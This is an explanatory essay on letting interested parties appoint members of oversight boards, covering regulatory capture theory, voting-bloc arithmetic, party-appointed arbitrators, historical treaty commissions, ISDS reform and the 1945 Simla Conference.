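# Letting interested parties appoint members of oversight boards: when it leads to capture and when it works

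## What an appointment right is and how many seats give control

An oversight board is a group with authority to approve, refuse, correct or penalise what others do. Examples include arbitration tribunals, fishery councils, the boards of some financial regulators and the authorities that license research on embryos. Sometimes a government picks all the members, but often the people the board oversees, or their opponents, choose some of them. Companies that run social media or develop AI have recently set up their own boards, and one proposal would give AI companies seats on a body that sets standards for the most capable models.

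Critics of letting interested parties appoint members of an oversight board expect the board to end up working for whoever appointed its members. Defenders answer that outsiders don't know the business, and that people obey a board more readily when they helped choose it. Both sides can cite real boards as examples. The outcome depends largely on details that a phrase like "industry seats" leaves out, such as who can dismiss a member and what happens when the board fails to decide.

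### Nominating, appointing, removing, paying

An interested party is a person, firm, group or state that gains or loses from the board's decisions. This includes the company the board supervises, its competitors, its workers and the people living beside its factory. A public member is someone with no current tie to the industry, so a retired executive can qualify.

An appointment right is the power to put a person on the board without anyone else's consent. A nomination right is weaker, because its holder proposes a person whom someone else may accept or refuse. A reserved seat is one that only a member or nominee of a named group may fill. Reserving a seat doesn't determine who chooses the person to fill it. For example, a law might reserve two seats for engineers and let a minister pick the engineers.

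How much weaker a right to nominate is than a right to appoint depends on the minister's power to refuse names. If the minister can keep sending the list back, the nominating party can do little more than make suggestions. If the minister must choose one of three names on the party's list, the party will list three people it finds acceptable, and nomination comes close to appointment. A veto lets a party keep a person off the board. A party that keeps refusing names can also hold a seat empty, and under some voting rules an empty seat has the same effect as a vote.

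An appointment right alone shows little about who has influence over a member after she is appointed, because the powers to reappoint, remove and pay her may belong to someone else. Suppose a company appoints a member for a single six-year term, cannot dismiss her, and pays a levy that funds her salary, which is fixed by law. The company has very little hold on her once she takes her seat. Now suppose a minister appoints her, but the company decides each year whether to renew her contract and at what fee. She has a reason to think about the company before every vote, although it had no part in selecting her.

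### What counts as capture

Critics fear capture, a board's steady tendency to serve an interested party at the expense of the people it exists to protect. The best-known theory of capture comes from the economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries as a rule acquire their own regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit.

Stigler reasoned that an industry has more reason to take part in politics than the people who bear the cost of the favours it wins. An industry can profit from the state's power to tax, forbid and compel. It can seek subsidies, limits on new competitors, curbs on substitute products, or fixed prices. In return, it can offer the votes and resources that a political party needs. The cost is spread over many people, so each loses only a little. Stigler put the cost of American oil import quotas at $5 billion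 a year or more, yet hardly any driver would have gained by studying quota policy. According to ProMarket (2021), he drew on the economist Mancur Olson's point that a compact group of producers organises more easily than a mass of consumers.

Some of his evidence came from weight limits on lorries in the early 1930s, when American railways were losing short-haul freight to the roads. He reasoned that if the limits followed the strength of the interests involved, states would allow heavier lorries where farmers owned many of them, where the average rail haul was long (lorries competed poorly over long distances) and where the roads were good. All three predictions held. Together, the three factors accounted for about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheeled lorries, but only a quarter for six-wheeled ones. Texas and Louisiana protected the railways more openly. They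 allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds on a lorry that served one railway station, but only 7,000 on a lorry that served two or more and so competed with the trains.

Economists had complained for years that the Interstate Commerce Commission favoured the railways it regulated. At the end of the article, Stigler said it was pointless to preach to the commissioners or to the people who appointed them. He argued that getting a different commission would require changing its political support and rewarding commissioners on some basis unrelated to their services to the carriers. If he was right, the rights to reappoint and to pay commissioners are at least as important as the right to appoint them.

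Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, note that Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", though people now closely associate the two. The article also claims too much, which a fiftieth-anniversary essay in ProMarket lists first among its weaknesses while defending its contributions. Stigler himself allowed for exceptions, such as the heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards. His method is a more serious problem. He wanted to infer a regulation's purpose from its effects, treating whoever gained as the intended winner. But nearly every rule leaves somebody better off, so an investigator can find winners whether or not the rule was meant to help them.

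Daniel Carpenter and David Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a much stricter test. Anyone who alleges capture should first give an account of the public interest that is specific enough to turn out to be wrong. They should then show that policy shifted away from that interest and toward the industry's. Finally, they should show that the industry intended the shift and acted to produce it, with enough effect to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. Showing that the industry benefited or had a motive is not enough. Carpenter and Moss concede that this test will miss some real cases, but judge that people far more often allege capture where there is none.

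In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, wrote a letter advising a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission. He wrote that the commission satisfied the popular demand for supervision of the railways, though the supervision was almost entirely nominal, and that it would come to share the railways' view as it got older. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof that the railways had captured the commission. Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter contains a prediction by one potentially interested observer and no direct evidence that the prediction came true.

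The first requirement is the hardest to meet, because people disagree about what the public interest is. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests using the statute as the standard, so that capture means special interests have pulled policy away from what the legislature intended. This suits a public board founded by law, but it is harder to apply to a board that a company set up by its own charter, because the company also wrote the board's purpose.

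Industry influence is usually hard to document, which is why so many allegations of capture skip the third requirement. When a firm has the right to appoint a board member, there is an undisputed record of whom it picked and when, so its action is easy to prove. Its intent still needs separate evidence, because the firm may simply have sent the best engineer it had. Somebody also has to show that the board's decisions shifted against the people the board was meant to protect.

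Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak if special interests reduce the good that regulation does but leave the public better off than with no regulation, and strong if the public would do better to scrap the arrangement or replace it entirely. In the conclusion to the same volume, they suspect that strong capture is far less common. If they are right, evidence that an interested party has bent a board's decisions isn't enough to decide whether to abolish the board, or even whether to take away that party's seats.

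Capture can lead to more regulation or less. The firms Stigler described wanted rules that kept rivals out. According to Carpenter and Moss, much of the recent alarm concerns firms that want weaker rules or enforcement, which they call corrosive capture. A board that licenses products is open to both kinds, because an established company's appointees can reject a newcomer's product and approve the company's own with little scrutiny.

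### How an appointment changes a vote

The simplest way to influence a board is to appoint people who already agree with you. No one has to make a bargain or break a rule, because the member votes as she thinks right and the appointing party knew roughly what she thought when it picked her. Stigler described the same process in elections, where industries that a legislator has refused will work to elect a more accommodating successor. Rules about gifts and conflicts of interest don't prevent this, since there is no gift and the member may have no money at stake.

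A member who wants another term, or a job in the industry afterwards, has a reason to please whoever can provide it. Stigler suspected that legislative leaders took a good part of their pay in rewards of this kind, and thought this might explain why so many of them were lawyers. Everyone needs a lawyer, so an industry can reward a congressman by sending business to his law firm, whereas it would have to bribe a congressman who was a doctor. Threats can also influence a member. Carpenter and Moss cite models in which a regulator wants to serve the public but holds back for fear of political or legal retaliation.

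This kind of capture is hard to prove. A US telecommunications commissioner cast pivotal votes in a series of industry-friendly decisions and, just over a year later, left for a senior post at Comcast, a company the commission regulated. Carpenter and Moss find capture plausible in this case but do not call it proved. She might have voted the same way with no job in view, and Comcast might have hired her because it liked the views she already held.

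Appointees can also shape what the other members hear. An insider can tell them which tests are feasible and which past failures were flukes, and often they cannot check. This influence doesn't depend on votes, so a single seat may be enough. Over years, it can also change how the other members think. James Kwak, in a chapter of the Carpenter and Moss volume, calls the result cultural capture. Regulators who deal constantly with an industry pick up its assumptions and vocabulary until they have trouble imagining another approach, and they may not notice this happening. Carpenter and Moss hold claims of cultural capture to the same standard as any other claim of capture, so a general change in the intellectual climate counts only if firms deliberately worked for it, for their own benefit and at the public's expense.

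A safeguard against one of these may do nothing about the others. A single long term removes the hope of reappointment, but the appointing party will still pick a friend, and may choose more carefully because it gets only one pick. An independent technical staff gives the board better information, but it won't change the mind of a member who arrived already convinced.

### The case for giving interested parties seats

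Insiders know more than outsiders, which worries critics of appointment rights but is also the basis of the defenders' case. Nine outsiders who have to rule on an unfamiliar technology will need advice, and most of the people qualified to give it work in the industry or used to. Defenders therefore think it is better to have these experts on the board, where the other members can question them and everyone knows who appointed them.

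It is even harder for outsiders to learn about a particular firm's affairs. A company that expects hostile treatment will disclose only what the law requires. If a board member can explain an alarming test result in context, the company risks less by sharing it, and the board may learn of problems it would otherwise have missed.

Some boards cannot exist without the parties' agreement, and the parties may not agree unless they can appoint members. For example, two firms in different countries may each distrust the other's courts and accept a tribunal only if each can name a member, with a neutral chair between them. Even where a board could exist without appointment rights, they can make people more likely to obey it. Inspectors see only a small part of what goes on, so a regulator depends on people following rules when nobody is looking, and people are more likely to do that if they think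 their side got a hearing.

The lawyer Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite developed the best-known theory of how to get these benefits without capture, in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) and an article, *Tripartism*. They argue that regulators and firms learn to cooperate when they meet repeatedly and have some discretion in how they treat each other, but that the same conditions encourage capture and corruption. The usual remedies are to limit officials' discretion, rotate staff, and have one agency cover several industries so that it isn't tied to any one of them. These make capture harder but also prevent the familiarity on which cooperation depends. Ayres and Braithwaite would keep the close relationship but give public interest groups real power in the process as a third party, hence the name tripartism.

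They even conclude that some forms of capture are desirable, because an agency can overlook costs that its orders impose, and a firm with influence over the agency can force it to consider them.

Tripartism is an argument for seating an industry's opponents beside it. A board with seats for the industry but none for its opponents has the closeness that Ayres and Braithwaite worried about, without the remedy they proposed. Their argument is also theoretical, based on game theory and a view of how citizens should share in power, so evidence that a third party restrains the other two has to come from actual boards. How much any group can do with its seats depends first on the voting rule.

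### Counting the votes

Suppose a board of nine decides by majority vote whether a manufacturer may release a new product, and each member independently has a 30% chance of favouring release. The chance that at least five members favour it is about 10%. The board is much less likely to approve the product than a single member would be, because approval needs five people to favour release at once when each is more likely to oppose it.

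Now the manufacturer gains the right to appoint three members, who all always vote for release. Members who always vote together form a bloc, and this one needs only two more votes from the other six members. The chance that none of the six votes for release is 0.7 to the sixth power, or about 12%, and the chance that exactly one does is about 30%. That leaves a 58% chance that the board releases the product. Appointing a third of the members has made release almost six times as likely, even though the other members' views haven't changed.

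The general formula takes a board of n members, a bloc of k, and q votes needed to win, with each member outside the bloc agreeing with probability p. The bloc's chance of winning is

P = sum, from j = q−k to j = n−k, of C(n−k, j) × p^j × (1−p)^(n−k−j)

Here j is the number of other members who side with the bloc, and C(n−k, j) is the number of ways to pick j people out of n−k. The sum covers every outcome in which the bloc gets at least the q−k extra votes it needs. If k is at least q, the bloc always wins without other votes.

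If release takes six votes instead of five, the three loyal members need three allies, and their chance falls to 26%. Their chance rises to about 88% if release is the default, meaning that the product goes on sale unless six members vote to stop it. The three loyal members will never vote to stop it, so all six of the others must, which happens about 12% of the time. In the formula, this is the case q = 4, since four members who decline to stop the product are enough to release it.

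The chance of release under these rules, for different numbers of loyal seats, works out as follows.

| Loyal seats out of nine | Release takes five votes | Release takes six votes | Release unless six vote to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 3% | 27% |
| 1 | 19% | 6% | 45% |
| 2 | 35% | 13% | 67% |
| 3 | 58% | 26% | 88% |
| 4 | 83% | 47% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 76% | 100% |

The default can matter more than the number of seats. On a nine-member board that needs six votes to stop a product, one loyal member helps the manufacturer more than three would if the board needed six votes to release it, and nearly as much as four would. Either rule could be described as requiring a supermajority. When release is the default, a manufacturer with four loyal seats can't lose, because stopping the product takes six votes and only five other members remain. With three loyal seats, it can't lose if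 one of the other six members is ill or one of their seats is vacant. A manufacturer that can veto appointments can therefore gain the equivalent of a vote by keeping one of those seats empty.

The same arithmetic gives a first look at tripartism. If three members always vote against release, the manufacturer's three always vote for it, and the three in the middle each favour it with probability 0.3, the chance of release under majority rule drops from 58% to 22%. That is still about double the figure for nine unattached members. The two blocs cancel out and leave the decision to three people, who are more likely than nine to produce a majority for something each of them probably opposes. If the product is released unless six members vote to stop it, all three in the middle must join the opponents to block it, so the chance of release is 66% even though the two sides have equal seats.

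Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist and psychiatrist, began the scientific study of such blocs in 1946, with the newly founded United Nations in mind. Felsenthal and Machover (2004) recount in *Voting Power Measurement* that he considered a "resolute" bloc, whose members always vote together, among "indifferent" voters, who are equally likely to vote either way (p = 0.5 in the notation above). He measured a voter's power by how far the chance of being on the winning side exceeds 50%, and later doubled that figure. On the doubled scale, one member of a nine-person board under majority rule has a power of 0.27, and a bloc of three has 0.78. Setting p at 0.3 turns his general measure into an estimate for decisions where the members outside the bloc lean against what it wants.

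Scholars forgot Penrose's work for decades and instead used an index that the game theorists Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik published in 1954. The index treats power as a share in a fixed prize that the winners divide. Felsenthal and Machover object that many votes produce something good or bad for everybody rather than a prize to divide. Most of an oversight board's decisions are of this kind. The index also gives nine equal members one ninth each whether a decision takes five votes or all nine, so it doesn't help compare voting rules.

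The nine-member example assumes that the six other members vote independently, but real members read the same test report and discuss it with each other. Suppose instead that two in three products are poor, and that each unattached member favours releasing a poor product with probability 0.05 and a good one with probability 0.8. The average is still 0.3, but nine unattached members now release 33% of products by majority vote, and three loyal seats raise that only to 35%, compared with the rise from 10% to 58% in the original example. When the evidence is clear, the other members are rarely divided, so a minority bloc can change few majority votes. The bloc is still dangerous if the default is release. If products go out unless six members vote to stop them, the same three seats raise releases from 33% to 51%, and almost all the additional products are poor. The share of poor products that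 the board releases rises from less than one in a thousand to about one in four.

Appointees may also be less than fully loyal. If each of the three favours release with probability 0.8 instead of always, the 58% in the first example falls to 40%. Appointees of different firms may not act together, since rivals rarely want the same thing. Luther Martin, a delegate to the US Constitutional Convention of 1787, worried that each state's members of the House of Representatives would vote as a bloc and that the large states would dominate. Felsenthal and Machover, citing the political scientist William Riker, report that party, region and economic interest divided the members far more than their states did.

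Finally, p can change once the appointees start talking to the other members. If three well-informed insiders persuade the others enough that each favours release with probability 0.4, the chance of a majority rises from 58% to 77%. If the others come to see the insiders as the company's delegates and discount what they say, and p falls to 0.2, the chance drops to 34%.

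## Arbitrators and judges chosen by the parties

In arbitration, the parties to a dispute take it to private judges and agree in advance to accept the ruling. The usual tribunal has three members, and each side may appoint one. An ordinary court would not let a party appoint a judge in its own case.

Researchers have paid particular attention to investment arbitration, in which a foreign company brings a claim against the government of the country where it invested. The claim usually rests on one of some 2,700 treaties that protect investors. The company and the government each appoint an arbitrator. As the arbitrator Albert Jan van den Berg explains in *Qualified Investment Arbitrators?*, the parties then agree on a third member to preside, or leave that choice to their two appointees or to the institution administering the case.

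The parties pay the arbitrators. A party can't dismiss its own appointee during the case, though it can challenge any member it considers biased. At ICSID, the World Bank centre whose rules govern about two-thirds of these cases, the other two members normally decide the challenge. If a party appoints nobody, an outside authority can fill the seat, so a government can't stop the case by refusing to take part.

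### The contest over the third member

If both appointees vote for the side that appointed them, the presiding arbitrator decides the case alone. Each party then has most to gain from influencing who presides. Peinhardt and Miller (2026) note in *Dissenting for career advancement* that the two appointees usually choose the presiding arbitrator. An appointee who can persuade the other to accept a sympathetic one may help her side more than an appointee who only votes for it.

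An obviously partisan arbitrator is badly placed to persuade the tribunal's chair. Peinhardt and Miller cite several experienced practitioners who warn that the chair soon notices the partisanship and discounts what that arbitrator says.

Loyal appointees also make the tribunal less accurate. If three arbitrators judge independently and each is right 80% of the time, their majority is right about 90% of the time. If the two party appointees always vote for opposite sides, the chair decides every case, and the tribunal is right only 80% of the time.

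A chair who wants more appointments must be acceptable to both companies and governments, so she has a reason to avoid a one-sided record. That may keep her fair, or it may tempt her to favour whichever side lost last time. Peinhardt and Miller cite a study by Weijia Rao, who found that arbitrators tend to vote against their earlier reputations, perhaps to look more neutral.

An equal say over the deciding member doesn't help both sides equally if one of them knows the candidates better. In disputes between brokerage firms and their customers, the parties choose arbitrators from a randomly generated list. *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) examined roughly 9,000 securities cases and found that some arbitrators consistently favoured the industry and others the consumer. Although the list was random, an industry-friendly arbitrator had a 40% better chance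 of selection than a consumer-friendly one. A large brokerage firm goes through arbitration many times and can learn which arbitrators favour the industry, while most customers go through it once.

### The Jay Treaty commissions

The United States and Britain faced the problem of choosing a deciding member under the Jay Treaty of 1794. The treaty created three commissions to settle disputes left over from the American War of Independence and from Britain's new war with France. One commission had to identify the river that the earlier peace treaty called the St Croix, which formed part of the boundary with Canada. Each government chose one commissioner, and those two chose a third, according to HistoryCentral's *Jay's Treaty*. They agreed on Egbert Benson, an American judge, and the commission settled the question in 1798.

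The other two commissions had five members each. One met in Philadelphia to decide how much the United States owed British merchants for pre-war debts that they couldn't collect from Americans. The other met in London and dealt mainly with American ships and cargoes that the British had seized. Under Trans-Lex's text of the *Treaty of Amity Commerce and Navigation*, each government appointed two commissioners, and those four had to agree unanimously on a fifth. If they couldn't, each side proposed one person and they drew lots between the two.

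Drawing lots guaranteed that the fifth seat would be filled, but it gave neither side a reason to propose a moderate. A loyal friend was as likely to be drawn as a moderate and would be more useful to the side that proposed him. Once the other four members failed to agree on a fifth, one country would probably end up with a three-to-two majority.

In Philadelphia, the draw gave Britain the majority. The American commissioners rejected the majority's view of which debts their government was liable for, and in 1799 they walked out. The treaty required the fifth commissioner and at least one from each side to be present, so the board could no longer decide anything. In a convention of 1802, the United States agreed to pay Britain £600,000 instead.

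In London, the draw instead gave the fifth seat to an American, the painter John Trumbull. Britain suspended the London commission after the Philadelphia walkout but allowed it to resume in 1802, and it finished its work in 1804.

Both commissions had the same appointment rules and quorum, and in each a lottery gave one country control. The outvoted side could stop the proceedings in either city. The Americans did so permanently, while the British returned once the two governments had settled the debts. Appointing two of the five members was not enough to make either country accept being outvoted by the other three.

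In a later dispute, the United States and Britain gave outsiders the deciding votes. The Treaty of Washington of 1871 set up a tribunal to rule on American claims over the *Alabama* and other warships built in Britain for the Confederacy. Each government appointed one member, and the heads of state of Italy, Switzerland and Brazil appointed the other three. Britain lost and paid the award, although its appointee refused to sign it.

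### Three members a side and no neutral

In 1903 the two countries tried to settle the boundary between Alaska and Canada with a tribunal that had no outside members. The dispute had become urgent after the Klondike gold rush began in 1897. According to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Alaska Boundary Dispute*, Canada wanted a direct route from the gold fields to the Pacific fjords, while the United States wanted to keep control of the land in between.

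The convention, which the U.S. State Department has published, provided for "six impartial jurists of repute". The American president and the British king each appointed three. An award needed a majority of all six. If the American members voted together, they needed only one of the other three to win, and a tie would have produced no award and left the Americans in control of the territory.

President Theodore Roosevelt appointed Elihu Root, Henry Cabot Lodge and George Turner. In a Canadian account that a history website reprinted in 2020, F. C. Wade objected that none of them fitted the convention's description. Root was a member of the government whose claim he would judge, Senator Lodge had long spoken against Canada's position, and Turner, also a senator, was there to reassure business on the Pacific coast. Britain had no power to refuse them. The convention's requirement that members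 be "impartial" had little force because each side judged whether its own appointees met it.

The king appointed two Canadians, Allen Aylesworth and Louis-Amable Jetté, and the Lord Chief Justice of England, Lord Alverstone. Alverstone voted with the three Americans on the main points, giving them a four-to-two majority. The tribunal accepted neither side's claim in full. *Maritime Jurisdiction in the Dixon Entrance* describes the tribunal's line as closer to the one on official Russian maps from shortly after the 1825 treaty that had defined the boundary. But the tribunal also gave the United States two islands at the mouth of the Portland Channel, which Canadians regarded as critical.

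Aylesworth and Jetté refused to sign the award. In their protest (reproduced in *Diplomatic Victory for USA*, 2020), they said that the findings on the islands and the mountain line were not judicial. Roosevelt called the award the greatest diplomatic victory of the age. Alverstone defended his votes on legal grounds, but many Canadians suspected that he had betrayed them.

He may have been the only member who judged the case on its merits, or he may have been serving Britain, which had more to gain from good relations with Washington than from a strip of the Alaskan coast. His vote fits either account. Britain held the right to appoint, even though Canada stood to lose the land. A seat reserved for one side of a dispute can still fail the people it is supposed to represent if someone with different interests chooses who fills it.

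### How often appointees favour their appointers

The International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, offers a larger sample of votes. The UN General Assembly and Security Council elect its fifteen permanent judges, each from a different country. A state that is party to a case can appoint an ad hoc judge if none of the permanent judges has its nationality (Ma and Guo, 2018, *Are ICJ judges biased?*).

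Ad hoc judges matter less than party appointees on a tribunal of three. If both states appoint one, the court has seventeen members and a side needs nine votes. If its own judge votes for it, it needs eight of the fifteen permanent judges, the same number it would need without ad hoc judges.

Posner and de Figueiredo (2005), in *Is the International Court of Justice Biased?*, analysed judges' votes in cases from 1946 to 2004 and found strong statistical evidence that judges favour the states that appoint them. Ma and Guo, in *An Empirical Study of the Voting Pattern of Judges*, found the same favouritism towards judges' home or appointing states between 2005 and 2016.

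Posner and de Figueiredo also found strong evidence that judges favour states about as wealthy as their own. A judge owes those states nothing, so gratitude and hope of reappointment can't easily explain the preference. Judges seem to bring a national outlook to the court, and that outlook may also explain some of their support for their own governments.

Arbitration tribunals often keep their votes private, so researchers look at dissenting opinions. In an article completed in 2009, van den Berg surveyed about 150 published decisions in investment cases. In 34 of them, or 22%, a party-appointed arbitrator had written a separate opinion, and each time the losing side had appointed that arbitrator. If winners' and losers' appointees had been equally likely to write these opinions, the chance of all 34 coming from losers' appointees would have been about one in 17 billion. In *Charles Brower's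 problem with 100 per cent* (2015), van den Berg argues that parties may have come to expect their appointee to dissent whenever they lose.

Brower and Rosenberg, in *The Death of the Two-Headed Nightingale*, reply that the other 78% of the decisions had no dissent. They are right that this counts against the idea that appointees are simply delegates, because two delegates for opposite sides could never agree on a winner and every case would produce a dissent. But unanimity doesn't prove that the appointees were neutral. An arbitrator can sign an award against her side in exchange for lower damages, and Peinhardt and Miller cite research on American judges that found the threat of a dissent can change a ruling even if nobody writes the dissent.

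Brower and Rosenberg also point out that the US Supreme Court had a dissent rate of 62%, and the Supreme Court of Canada 25%. Van den Berg answers that the parties to a case don't appoint those judges. He is concerned with who dissents and in whose favor, which the overall rate doesn't measure. Brower and Rosenberg offer a better explanation when they argue that a competent lawyer picks an arbitrator who already shares the client's outlook. Van den Berg accepts that this may explain some of the dissents but doubts that it explains all of them.

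Peinhardt and Miller used a much larger set of cases, including every known investment case completed by 2022, and found a weaker pattern. Only 14% of cases had a dissent. First dissents by investors' appointees favoured the investor 70% of the time, and those by governments' appointees favoured the government 76% of the time. They suggest that these figures may differ from van den Berg's because of the choice of cases or how they classified the opinions. Either way, appointees strongly favour the side that appointed them, but some dissent in favour of the other side.

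They also followed the careers of 472 arbitrators, because arbitrators are appointed for one case at a time and depend on being appointed again. After a first dissent, an arbitrator's later roles were 28 percentage points more likely to be as a government's appointee and 11 points more likely to be as an investor's. Dissenting for the investor raised the chance of appointment by an investor by 19 points, and dissenting for the government raised the chance of appointment by a government by 27. Dissenters were 17 points less likely to preside.

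This fits the idea that arbitrators use dissents to advertise their loyalties, and that doing so loses them the trust they need to chair a tribunal. Peinhardt and Miller caution that these are correlations. The figures are also shares of the roles people held, so a rise in one role means a fall in another, and they do not show that dissenters got more work overall. And as with the telecommunications commissioner who went to Comcast, a party may simply like the views a dissenter already held. Charles Brower dissented more often than anyone else in the data, with ten dissents.

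### An experiment on loyalty

An appointee might favour the side that chose her for two reasons, which are hard to separate using records of real cases. The party may have picked somebody who already agreed with it, which researchers call the selection effect. Or the appointment itself may have changed how she judged the case, even if she was trying to be fair, which they call the affiliation effect. Concealing who made an appointment could reduce the affiliation effect but would not stop parties from picking sympathetic people.

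Puig and Strezhnev (2017), in *Affiliation Bias in Arbitration*, used an experiment to separate the effect of being appointed by a party from the views arbitrators already held. They gave working arbitrators a short description of an imaginary case and asked how the parties should share the costs of the arbitration. They told some participants, chosen at random, that one of the parties had appointed them, and told the others that they did not know who had appointed them. Because the assignment was random, the two groups should have had similar views to begin with, so any difference in their answers could be attributed to the appointment.

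Sergio Puig summarises the results in Wolters Kluwer's *Blind Appointments and International Arbitrators*. Among 266 participants, those with a party appointment were roughly 20 percentage points more likely to make the other party bear costs. No real party had interviewed them, nobody was paying them for the case, and no future appointment depended on their answers.

This experiment is the best evidence that an appointment alone can produce some loyalty, but it covers only decisions about costs. Arbitrators have wide discretion over costs, so a slight preference could affect their answers more easily than it might on whether a government broke a treaty. The participants also answered alone, with no colleagues to challenge them, and Puig acknowledges that the experiment can't show how individual biases affect a whole tribunal.

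Puig suggests blind appointments, in which each side still picks an arbitrator but the arbitrators don't know who picked them. A reader of his article replied that the arbitrators would probably work it out once the parties began making their arguments, because each party would have chosen someone who clearly leaned towards its case.

### Should parties keep the right to appoint?

Jan Paulsson, a prominent arbitrator, argued in 2010 that letting each party appoint an arbitrator creates a moral hazard, because it invites parties to look for someone who will help them win. He proposed that the parties choose every arbitrator jointly or leave the choice to a neutral body, preferably from an existing list of qualified people.

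Brower and Rosenberg think this would deprive arbitration of its legitimacy. They argue that a party that helped create the tribunal will trust it more and be less likely to contest the award when it loses. They add that a fixed list would make selection political, because candidates would need connections with governments or the institution to get onto it. They also share the view that an obviously partisan arbitrator is of little use to the party that appointed her.

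Surveys suggest that parties want to keep appointing arbitrators. *Reconceptualizing the Party-Appointed Arbitrator and the Meaning of Impartiality* (Rogers, 2023) cites a 2017 survey in which 79% of respondents felt that party appointments increase a party's confidence in the process and 66% wanted to keep them. Only 7% had a lot of confidence that institutions would make good appointments. In a 2008 survey, 84% of respondents said that the other side had fully complied with the award in more than three-quarters of cases.

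It is harder to show that parties comply with awards because they appointed an arbitrator. Nearly all parties appoint one, which leaves few other tribunals for comparison, and a company may comply because a court could otherwise seize its assets. Brower and Rosenberg list the Jay Treaty first among their precedents for the right to appoint, but the Americans walked out of the treaty's Philadelphia commission even though they had appointed two of its five members.

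Catherine Rogers thinks party-appointed arbitrators can keep a panel from agreeing too early, a benefit she believes both camps have missed. Three polite professionals who value consensus may settle on an answer and stop looking for problems with it. An appointee who feels bound to see that her side gets a proper hearing can act as a devil's advocate and make the others answer the best argument against their view. The opposing appointee keeps her in check by doing the same. Rogers also considers most empirical studies of these arbitrators' bias deeply flawed, and argues that anyone who judges will have some bias.

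This is a better argument for party appointments than the parties' own satisfaction, but it depends on both sides having a seat and on the chair not being committed to either. Rogers also criticises the usual defence for focusing on whether the parties see the tribunal as legitimate and neglecting everyone else. An award against a government can cost taxpayers money or discourage the government from restricting a mine. Neither the taxpayers nor the people who live near the mine appoint an arbitrator, so a tribunal that both parties trust may still serve them badly.

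### Taking the choice away from the parties

Some governments have begun to remove party appointments from their treaties. Rogers reports that the Netherlands dropped them from its 2019 model investment treaty. The European Union's trade agreement with Canada, signed in 2016, would replace them with a standing tribunal. A joint committee of the two sides appoints its fifteen members, five of them EU nationals, five Canadians and five from other countries. One member from each group hears each case, and the member from a third country presides. The tribunal's president assigns members to cases by an unpredictable rotation, and the investor has no part in choosing any of them.

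UNCITRAL, the UN's commission on international trade law, has been working on a wider reform since 2017. Its working group is drafting statutes for a permanent tribunal and a permanent appeals tribunal. Wolters Kluwer's *2025 in Review* describes broad support among delegates for letting each member state vote on the judges, generally from candidates in each regional group, and for a longer, non-renewable term. Judges would be assigned to cases at random. The non-renewable term would remove the hope of reappointment, and random assignment would prevent a party from picking someone for a particular dispute.

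The proposal would also end the balance between the two sides, because only states, which are the defendants in these cases, would choose the judges. Oguzhan Samanci and Shay Lakhter, whose work the Wolters Kluwer review discusses, ask whether such a system would adequately answer concerns about arbitrators' legitimacy. States have mixed interests, since a government that fears claims at home may also want protection for its companies abroad. But a state with few investors abroad and many claims against it would have good reason to vote for judges who favour governments.

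The draft statutes are not finished. Working Group III discussed the permanent tribunal in Vienna in March 2026 (UNCITRAL, *Report of Working Group III (Investor-State Dispute Settlement Reform)*, 2026). IISD describes progress as slow in *UNCITRAL Working Group III Advances ISDS Reform but Progress Remains Slow* (2026), and ICLRC's *Progress of ISDS Reform* gives 2027 as the planned completion date. Delegates were still discussing possible reforms when they met again in Ninh Binh, Viet Nam, from 7 to 9 September 2026, according to IOMed (2026), which attended as an observer.

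## Disputes over quotas of seats: India, the ILO and German companies

In arbitration, each side usually gets one seat, and it is clear who the sides are. But the founders of a board that represents religious communities, workers or employers have to decide how many seats each group gets and who may appoint its representatives. The second decision can cause more trouble, because millions of people can't pick a delegate unless some organisation acts for them, and rival organisations may claim that role.

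### The Simla Conference of 1945

Britain governed India through a Viceroy and his Executive Council. In June 1945 the Viceroy, Lord Wavell, proposed that every member of the council except himself and the commander-in-chief be an Indian politician until Indians could agree on a constitution. He offered equal numbers of seats to Muslims and "caste Hindus", meaning Hindus outside the Scheduled Castes, whom other Hindus had long treated as untouchable. He invited political leaders to Simla to discuss the plan.

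Two parties, Congress and the Muslim League, dominated the talks. Most members of Congress were Hindus, but the party claimed to speak for Indians of every religion. Its president, Abul Kalam Azad, was a Muslim. The League, led by Muhammad Ali Jinnah, wanted a separate Muslim state called Pakistan.

The number of seats was easier to settle than who would choose the Muslim members. One delegate protested that parity put 250 million people on a level with 90 million, but Congress was willing to accept it. V. P. Menon's *The Transfer of Power in India* (1957), an account by one of the conference's two secretaries, records that Azad told Wavell the day before the conference opened that Congress would not fight over parity but would fight over the method of selection, and would not let a single communal organisation put forward all the Muslim names. Jinnah told Wavell the same day that the League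 had the right to nominate every Muslim member.

Wavell asked the parties for lists with more names than there were seats, and planned to choose from them and perhaps add names of his own, so he was not offering anyone the right to appoint members. He would also keep his power to overrule the council. Jinnah refused to send a list. He wanted to agree on the League's members in private talks with Wavell. The previous Viceroy had accepted that method in 1940, according to Chawla's *Punjab Politics and the Wavell Plan*.

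On 11 July Wavell offered Jinnah four of the five Muslim seats, with the fifth going to a Muslim from Punjab who did not belong to the League. Wavell had picked the four League members but said he would consider others if Jinnah disliked his choices. Jinnah replied that the League must have all five seats. He also wanted a special safeguard, such as requiring a two-thirds majority for any measure the Muslims opposed. Wavell rejected both conditions, and three days later he told the conference that it had failed.

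In his closing speech, Jinnah said the League would apparently have been left with only two seats, because Congress claimed two of the Muslim places and Punjab one. Menon points out that this didn't match Wavell's offer of four, which none of the other delegates knew about.

### Why one seat mattered so much

Having five seats rather than four would have added little to the League's voting strength. According to Chawla, the planned council had sixteen members, including the Viceroy and the commander-in-chief, so the five Muslims would have been in a minority whoever chose them. Jinnah expected the Sikh and Scheduled Caste members to side with Congress. The fifth seat would have mattered more under the two-thirds rule he wanted. With all sixteen voting, a measure would have needed eleven votes, so five loyal members could have blocked it with one ally, while four would have needed two allies.

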